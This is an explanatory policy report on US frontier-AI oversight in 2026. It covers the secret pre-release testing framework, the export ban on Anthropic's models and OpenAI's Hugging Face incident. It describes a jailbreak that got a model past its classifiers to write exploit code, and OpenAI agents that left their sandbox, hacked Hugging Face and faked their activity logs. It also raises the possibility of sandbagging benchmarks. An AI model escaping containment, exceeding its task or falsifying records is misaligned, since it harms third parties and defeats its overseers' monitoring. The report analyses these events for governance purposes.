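The order therefore assigns the checking to government specialists but leaves the other three questions about accountability without a clear answer. Developers can decline the checks, and the order sets no consequences for declining or for a model that does badly.

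### The August framework

The order left the practical details to a "voluntary framework" that agencies would design with developers. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to release it more widely and noted that the order does not require publication.

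Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed at those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the document doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs and limits on which employees could use it. These precautions are sensible because an unreleased model that is good at hacking would be worth stealing.

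"State of the art" is closer to Sacks's account of the order than to a fixed threshold. This standard keeps the number of reviews small, but it rises as models improve. A model as capable as Mythos might no longer count as state of the art a year later, even if many hospitals still ran software it could break into.

The framework also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the exemption covered American open models, and that the rules would mainly affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit anything. Officials told the companies that Chinese open-weight models would not face testing either. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) adds that the exemption holds "at least for now".

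The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds alone. If the NSA finds a problem after release, a developer can restrict or switch off a closed model but not an open one, so a check before release is more useful for open models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for mandatory reviews of both kinds, although his company sells closed models and competes with open ones.

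There are still reasons for the gap. Open models tend to be some months behind the best closed ones, so officials will usually have examined a model with similar abilities before an open one appears, and defenders will have had time to repair some of the flaws it can find. The administration also wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, and reviewing only the American ones would put them at a disadvantage. A voluntary scheme has little to offer Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have no reason to care about. American officials can test a Chinese open model without permission, but only after it has been released to the public.

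### Attempts to see the rules

On August 3, the day before officials met the companies, five Democratic senators, including Warner, asked the administration for an unclassified account of its policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats in Congress were still asking in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

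The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies, and sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what the legal basis is. The government first sent 132 pages that revealed almost nothing (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

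The parties then agreed on a narrower request. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. It did have to describe what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list:

- **The framework itself**, a seven-page document dated July 31. The office cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privilege for internal deliberations and legal advice.
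- **A draft executive order** dated May 24, also seven pages long, which includes discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
- **Twenty-eight messages to AI companies**, sent between June 25 and September 17, that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The office said that the names came from confidential customer lists.

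The customer lists suggest that developers propose partners from among their own clients and the government clears them. The dates show that officials were clearing partners at least five weeks before the framework was finished. The only record the government offered on the framework's legal authority was a draft of the order, which suggests that no separate document sets out a statutory basis.

By early December the text had neither leaked nor come out in the lawsuit. Congress may have a better chance of getting it. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies. A committee with subpoena power can demand documents that are exempt from release under the information law, although the White House could claim executive privilege.

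### Voluntary or mandatory testing

The administration's best argument for a voluntary scheme is speed. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted. Federal agencies often take a year or more to write a formal rule, whereas the order lets the NSA change its benchmark whenever it needs to.

A developer may also be more willing to show officials an unfinished model, with its safeguards removed, if those officials cannot punish the developer for what they find. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the attempt to avoid a mandatory licensing regime but warned that the order must not become a way to punish companies for political reasons.

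A 90-day wait before every major release would also use up much of the American lead over China if Chinese open models are only a few months behind, as CNN's experts believe. Developers could keep working during the wait, but their customers could not use the new model. A 30-day period that overlaps with a company's own final tests would use up far less of the lead.

These arguments support flexible tests more strongly than they support optional participation. Congress could require developers to submit their most capable models while still letting the NSA update a classified benchmark every week and leaving the short review unchanged. A legal duty would mostly affect a company that wanted to skip the tests.

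So far the leading companies seem willing to take part. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". But industry executives told the Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up later. The progressive Center for American Progress considers the programme voluntary in name only, because the export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June post from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, also called the order a de facto system of involuntary preapproval.

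If they are right, companies cooperate because they fear what might happen if they don't, and the scheme loses much of the trust that was supposed to justify it. It also lacks the protections that normally come with a legal duty, such as written criteria and a right of appeal. Just Security argues that this may suit the largest developers, who can expect to influence how officials use their discretion and may gain from a system that is harder on smaller rivals. OpenAI's support for mandatory testing complicates that account, although Just Security argues that a mandatory version would only lock in the same advantages.

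A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute has asked the Senate for binding standards. In a letter of September 16, published by ARI (2026), the coalition argues that the government, not the companies, should set the rules, and that audits should be mandatory and independent. It accepts that voluntary commitments have brought some transparency, but says they cover only what the companies allow. The order supports this criticism, since developers have not promised the government access under it for biological risk or internal use.

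The administration has tried to fill part of that gap with more voluntary commitments. On December 3 its officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had all signed a White House AI accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal controls by January 31, 2027, including monitoring to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That monitoring addresses loss of control, which the June order does not. However, each company hires its own auditor, and CNA's account of the White House statement mentions no penalty for missing a deadline.

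### Secret criteria and public thresholds

The administration has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A published benchmark would show attackers which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous, and might reveal what the agency itself can do. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the benchmark's exact tasks, so that it stayed below the threshold while still being able to hack well.

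This reason does not apply to everything the government is withholding. The order classifies the benchmark but contains nothing on whether the framework should be classified. A foreign hacker would learn little from knowing how long a review can last, how a company can contest a decision, or what makes an organization eligible to be a trusted partner. It is more reasonable to protect the names of a developer's customers, but the government could withhold those and still publish the eligibility criteria.

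Neither the administration nor a developer has to release the results of a review or even say that one took place, so the public has no way to judge the companies. When Altman called the process productive, he did not say what the tests found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. A customer might still take his comment as a sign of government approval.

The public cannot judge the government either. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly give the Republican Party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. It has no evidence that this has happened, but under the present rules outsiders would not know if it had. Incompetence is as much of a worry as favouritism. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the June approvals were "opaque, almost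 vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff.

Khan spoke before the framework was complete, but the staffing problem has continued. The Associated Press found in November that CAISI had no permanent head and a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration has renamed CAISI to include the word "superintelligence". CAISI had also stopped publishing its findings, and officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office (N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*). Some people thought this could bring more money and influence, while critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress results, which outside experts could have checked for if the reports had been published.

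Secrecy also does commercial harm. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that only the big companies have read the rules. A smaller developer can't tell whether its next model will need a review, or plan a release date around one. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI companies have complained about this. The five senators used the argument about China against secrecy, saying that customers who fear a secret process could suddenly cut off an American model may choose a Chinese open model, which nobody can switch off.

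Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, offers the most detailed compromise. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and that some technical details should stay classified. She bases her proposal on export controls, for which the government has for decades published simple thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A company could measure its product and know whether the rules applied.

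For AI, the public part might be a training compute threshold or a list of hacking abilities that would trigger a review. The NSA would then run its classified tests on any model that met the public criteria. De Mooy also proposes that the government publish a maximum review period, give developers written reasons and a right of appeal, and release yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If the review period expired, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to restrict it.

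The comparison with encryption is imperfect because a key's length is fixed, while a model's hacking ability depends on its tools, how long it runs and how skilfully someone prompts it. Further training can also raise that ability while adding little to total compute. De Mooy recognizes this and treats the public threshold only as a first screen, backed by other checks and open to revision. Some companies would still design models to stay just below the threshold, but outsiders could at least see and criticize the rule they were avoiding.

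De Mooy's proposal to allow release by default after the deadline is more debatable. If the NSA needed 40 days to understand an unusual model, a 30-day limit could put a dangerous system on the market. Without a default, though, officials could prolong a review without having to justify the delay. De Mooy would require officials who want more time to name the law that allows it and give their reasons. Under the June order they could simply ask, and a developer that had seen what happened to Anthropic might find it hard to refuse.

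## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Officials did not publish the standard that either company's models had to meet.

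### June 9 to July 9

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and released it only to a small group of organizations for cyber defence. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking.

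At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company had taken both models offline by 10 p.m., according to Fortune (2026).

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter dropped the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organizations using Mythos 5. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 companies and institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed off the market.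 He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

By then, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, and a source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

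CAISI then ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

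### How an export rule took a model off the American market

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive civilian technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a company in San Francisco shows the controlled design of a chipmaking machine to a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa, it has exported the design to Canada. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

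American citizens kept the legal right to use Fable 5, but they lost access because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence and takes effect without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, usually for sales to particular customers, but no earlier one had been this broad.

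Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- A regulation that allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.
- A section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

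The first ground is much narrower than the order, which also shut out users in Britain and Canada. Both grounds also depend on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees.
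- **The outputs.** Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. A model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, but the letter did not say which controlled items it had in mind.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order restricted, and it is the hardest to defend. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not reach that far.

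Commerce could reply that access can transfer technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reverse engineering. The deemed export rule exempts the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

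Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on June 15, before the letter became public. The Harvard essay, which analysed the letter, called its legal backing "novel and uncertain". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case when access returned. No court has settled the question, so Commerce could use the same theory again.

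### The disputed jailbreak

The letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services could use the models, but it gave no facts showing how serious that risk was. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

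David Sacks gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said the jailbreak had broken through the barrier between the consumer product and Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). In his account, the administration imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

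Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and says that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, China's intelligence services could already have got this help from a Chinese model.

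Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. The tests also cover only what Amazon's report demonstrated, and a technique that gets past a safeguard once may work again for something worse. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The administration's request was therefore technically feasible, even if Anthropic was right that the danger was small.

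The government's assessment remains unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the department's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon. When asked who did the analysis, he named CAISI (S&P Global (2026)). Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since a strong safeguard may still be too weak for a very dangerous model. Whether it is too weak depends on how much risk is acceptable, and Commerce has not published the level it considers too high.

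### The claim of de facto licensing

The request to OpenAI came two weeks after the Anthropic order. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argued that the request showed the order was not a one-off, because the government was now holding up a second company's model. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but thinks the steps together amount to one. In his view, the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

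The June 12 letter required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license", although only for access by foreign nationals. No legal order required OpenAI to wait, and the White House could point to the clause in its June order that disclaims compulsory licensing. But Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary route. That gives companies good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

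| Feature of a licensing system | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed | Yes, for any foreign national | Not in law, but OpenAI waited for a go-ahead |
| Government testing | Yes, by CAISI | Yes, by CAISI |
| Limits on who can use the model | An approved list for Mythos 5 from June 26 | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Penalty for disobeying | Criminal and civil | None stated |
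| Published criteria | No | No |
| Deadline for a decision | No | No |
| Written reasons with evidence | No public ones | No public ones |
| Independent appeal | None offered, though a customer sued | None offered |

The process had most of the features that restrict a company but lacked most of those that protect it. A drug manufacturer knows broadly what its trials have to show, but OpenAI did not know in advance what would satisfy the government. Nor could a competitor learn much from OpenAI's experience.

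A company with no appeal and no deadline is also in a weak position to refuse other requests. Lutnick's June 26 letter recorded that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Four days later, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to some future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. The company made these promises while the government was deciding whether to let it sell its main new product. Some of the promises extended work Anthropic was already doing, and more testing may well make its models safer.

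Published criteria would be possible even though the technology is new. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on four points:

1. How much it adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools.
2. How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack.
4. How easily other people could find it.

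By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first point, since other models could do the same work. A jailbreak that let a beginner break into power grids with a single prompt would score high on at least the first and third points. The government could adopt a scale like this and publish the score at which it would restrict a model. It would need its own experts to score jailbreaks, because a developer should not decide how serious a failure of its own product is.

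Mayer Brown suggests using export law in a way similar to De Mooy's public thresholds. Commerce could put models above stated technical limits into an existing category for newly controlled technologies. The licensing claim would then be plainly true, but companies could at least read the rules.

The claim goes further than the evidence in one respect, because two interventions in one month, before the August framework existed, look more like improvisation than a settled system. The framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has filled the gaps.

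### The case for an emergency power

The government's best defence is that a dangerous model can do harm within hours. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to a huge number of users, and officials believed its main safeguard had failed. If they had spent months writing a public rule, the model would have stayed available, whereas an "is informed" letter takes effect the same day. The details of a jailbreak should also stay private until the developer has fixed it, because attackers could use them.

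Support for a government power to restrict AI models extends well outside the Trump administration. Even the Center for American Progress, which criticizes the order, says that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear power to restrict models temporarily. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. California's governor also proposed a shutdown power in September.

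Still, the need for speed justifies only the first few days. It can explain why Lutnick did not consult the public on June 12, but not why Commerce had still published no criteria when it lifted the controls 18 days later. It also does little to explain the treatment of GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had been previewing the model to officials for about a month, which gave them time to write down what they wanted.

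An emergency order also needs to fit the emergency. This one removed Fable 5 from American hospitals and schools to keep it from foreign spies, and barred some of the Anthropic researchers who could have helped fix the problem. Defenders in allied countries also lost access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every organization on the first approved list was American. A temporary order to patch or suspend Fable 5 for all users would have matched the stated concern better, but no federal statute clearly gives Commerce the power to issue one.

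### The Pentagon dispute and the fear of retaliation

Many people doubted the government's motives because it was already fighting Anthropic in court. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but it refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon relied on two statutes for the designation, and Anthropic challenged its use of each in a separate court.

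Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". Lin found that the Pentagon had punished the company for its public criticism and given it no chance to respond. An internal Pentagon memo had cited Anthropic's contacts with the press as a reason to raise the company's risk level (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*).

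On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the opposite way under the other statute, two to one. That law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

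Neither ruling addressed the export controls, and the evidence on whether they were also retaliation is mixed. Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and the warning came from one of Anthropic's investors. A week after the order, Trump said he did not consider the company a security threat (Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026)).

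The request to OpenAI supports the licensing claim and makes retaliation less likely as a full explanation, because OpenAI had no such quarrel with the Pentagon. The two criticisms of the administration therefore partly compete, since restricting every powerful model more consistently would make its actions look more like licensing than retaliation.

OpenAI got a negotiated preview, while Anthropic got a ban with criminal penalties. The difference may have come from the jailbreak, from Anthropic's response to it, or from hostility towards the company. Written reasons would help people tell which of these explanations was right, and would protect officials who had acted honestly.

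### Who checks the government

Officials who can take a product off the market need to answer for how they use that power. In June, the Commerce Department made the rule, judged the evidence and decided when to relent. Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licence applications. The public learned of the letter's contents because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

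On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick. They asked for the factual basis of the decision, whether other models had the same abilities, what Anthropic had to do to get its models back, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process set out in the section of the act that Commerce relied on for interim controls. The members offered to hear the answers in a classified session. In July, Kessler appeared before the Foreign Affairs Committee but declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House.

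The Center for American Progress proposes that any future restriction be subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review, and congressional override.

Disclosure would be the easiest to introduce. Commerce could announce each order when it issues it, give the developer the evidence within days, and publish a fuller account once the flaw is fixed. Congress could see the classified parts sooner. This would make it harder for officials to treat similar models differently without an explanation, though it would not stop a bad decision.

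Export controls are difficult to challenge in court. The 2018 act exempts most of Commerce's export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a developer would mainly have to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Courts are also slow by the industry's standards. In the Pentagon case, Lin issued a temporary injunction on March 26, after 27 days, which was very fast for a court but longer than the export controls lasted. A developer losing sales every day may prefer to make concessions, and the government can usually end a lawsuit by lifting the order before a judge rules.

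The Pentagon cases also show how much a statute's wording matters. Two courts looked at largely the same conduct, and Anthropic won under a law that requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary but lost under one that covers any manipulation. If Congress lets the president restrict any model that "may threaten national security", judges will probably defer to almost every order. If the law instead required officials to show a specific danger and explain why a narrower measure would not be enough, a court could test their evidence and reasoning.

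The congressional override would be weak if it required Congress to pass a new law to cancel a restriction, because the president could veto that law and Congress rarely overrides a veto. Congress could avoid this problem by making every restriction expire after, say, 30 days unless lawmakers vote to extend it. The president could still act within hours, but would need their support to keep a model off the market for long.

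## The Hugging Face incident and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. No one told them to. OpenAI disclosed its part five days after Hugging Face reported the break-in, although no state or federal rule clearly required it to. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance that long predate frontier models.

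### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. To see their full ability, it turned off the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 problems, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck went looking for answers on other companies' systems.

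A research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised inside OpenAI's network, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to KQED, Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. The agents obtained some private data and passwords, but nobody was physically hurt.

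OpenAI had several warnings. Its own account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give this sequence:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.
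- **July 5:** after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests.
- **July 10 to 12:** agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it.
- **July 19 to 21:** an alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its own models to the attack on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

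In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". In its fuller report of August 26, OpenAI conceded that some early signals warranted a faster response. It already monitored models' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these evaluations. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

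Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent report the same day. OpenAI limited their inquiry to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how it had handled the warnings. The public therefore has outside evidence about the models' behavior but depends mostly on OpenAI for information about its managers' conduct.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

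Developers must report four categories of critical safety incident to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. Three of these categories apply only when there is physical injury or very large losses.

Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Even if they had copied or tampered with a model's weights, OpenAI would have had to report it only if someone died or was physically injured as a result.

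The catastrophic risks the act describes include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and the company's known losses were far below the act's $1 billion threshold.

**Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but the act's definition again requires death or bodily injury.

**Deception of the developer.** This category needs no victim. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, break it into three conditions and think the Hugging Face incident may not meet all of them:

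1. The model used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena were unsure about this in July, because the agents might simply have tried every available way to solve the task. The evidence is now stronger, since METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.
2. It did so outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the incident probably meets this condition.
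3. The deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was small and mass casualties were a remote prospect. On the other side, hundreds of agents had cooperated for days in an attack that nobody ordered, and the same skills might work against a hospital or a power company.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told lawmakers on August 10 that the incident fell below the reporting threshold. He spoke 16 days before METR's findings about the logs came out. Given the later evidence, one can reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report the incident, but a company could also have concluded in good faith that it did not have to. That is a serious defect in a reporting rule, because the developer has to judge how dangerous an incident was before officials get the report they need to judge it themselves.

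Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, and it did not require deception or injury. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection. The bill's yearly outside audits might have made more difference, if an auditor had noticed that OpenAI was running dangerous tests without its usual monitoring.

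### New York's law and the June federal order

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force in July. According to Arnold and Llerena, it and the Illinois law define a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53, so a similar incident in 2027 would lead to the same legal argument in all three states. OpenAI would have met New York's 72-hour deadline, since it publicly disclosed the incident two days after its own alert.

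The June 2026 federal order did not require a report either, and its testing period would never have begun for a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Testing what a finished product can do also reveals little about how safely its developer runs experiments, and would not necessarily expose a weak test environment. The federal government's own specialists examined GPT-5.6, and news of a go-ahead for its release emerged on July 8. By OpenAI's timeline, agents inside the company regained access to the internet that same day.

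Older laws did not fill the gap either. California requires companies to disclose data breaches, but that duty falls on the hacked company, not on the company whose software did the hacking. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, people would call it cyber-espionage and probably a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That federal law generally requires intent, which is hard to show when no employee wanted the attack.

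### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on managers rather than a "rogue" AI. It alleges that they tested models they knew were dangerous, in an environment they knew or should have known was insecure, and it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

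OpenAI can reply that the agents used previously unknown software flaws. That is a fair answer for the first escape but a much weaker one for the attack on Hugging Face, because by then one OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet and the company had restarted its tests after a security incident. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board. If so, the company had a serious failure of internal communication, which is different from knowingly taking the risk but may still be negligent.

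The state makes two claims. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The state says OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes that could contain them. It alleges that OpenAI removed protections during experiments, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite signs that the sandbox had failed. The claim also covers other intrusions. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports one such allegation, that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

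To win its claim over the misleading statements, the state has to show that they were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. OpenAI's admission that it did not monitor these evaluations helps the state. The wording of OpenAI's statements will matter, since a company that promised to monitor most of its training runs did not necessarily promise to monitor every test.

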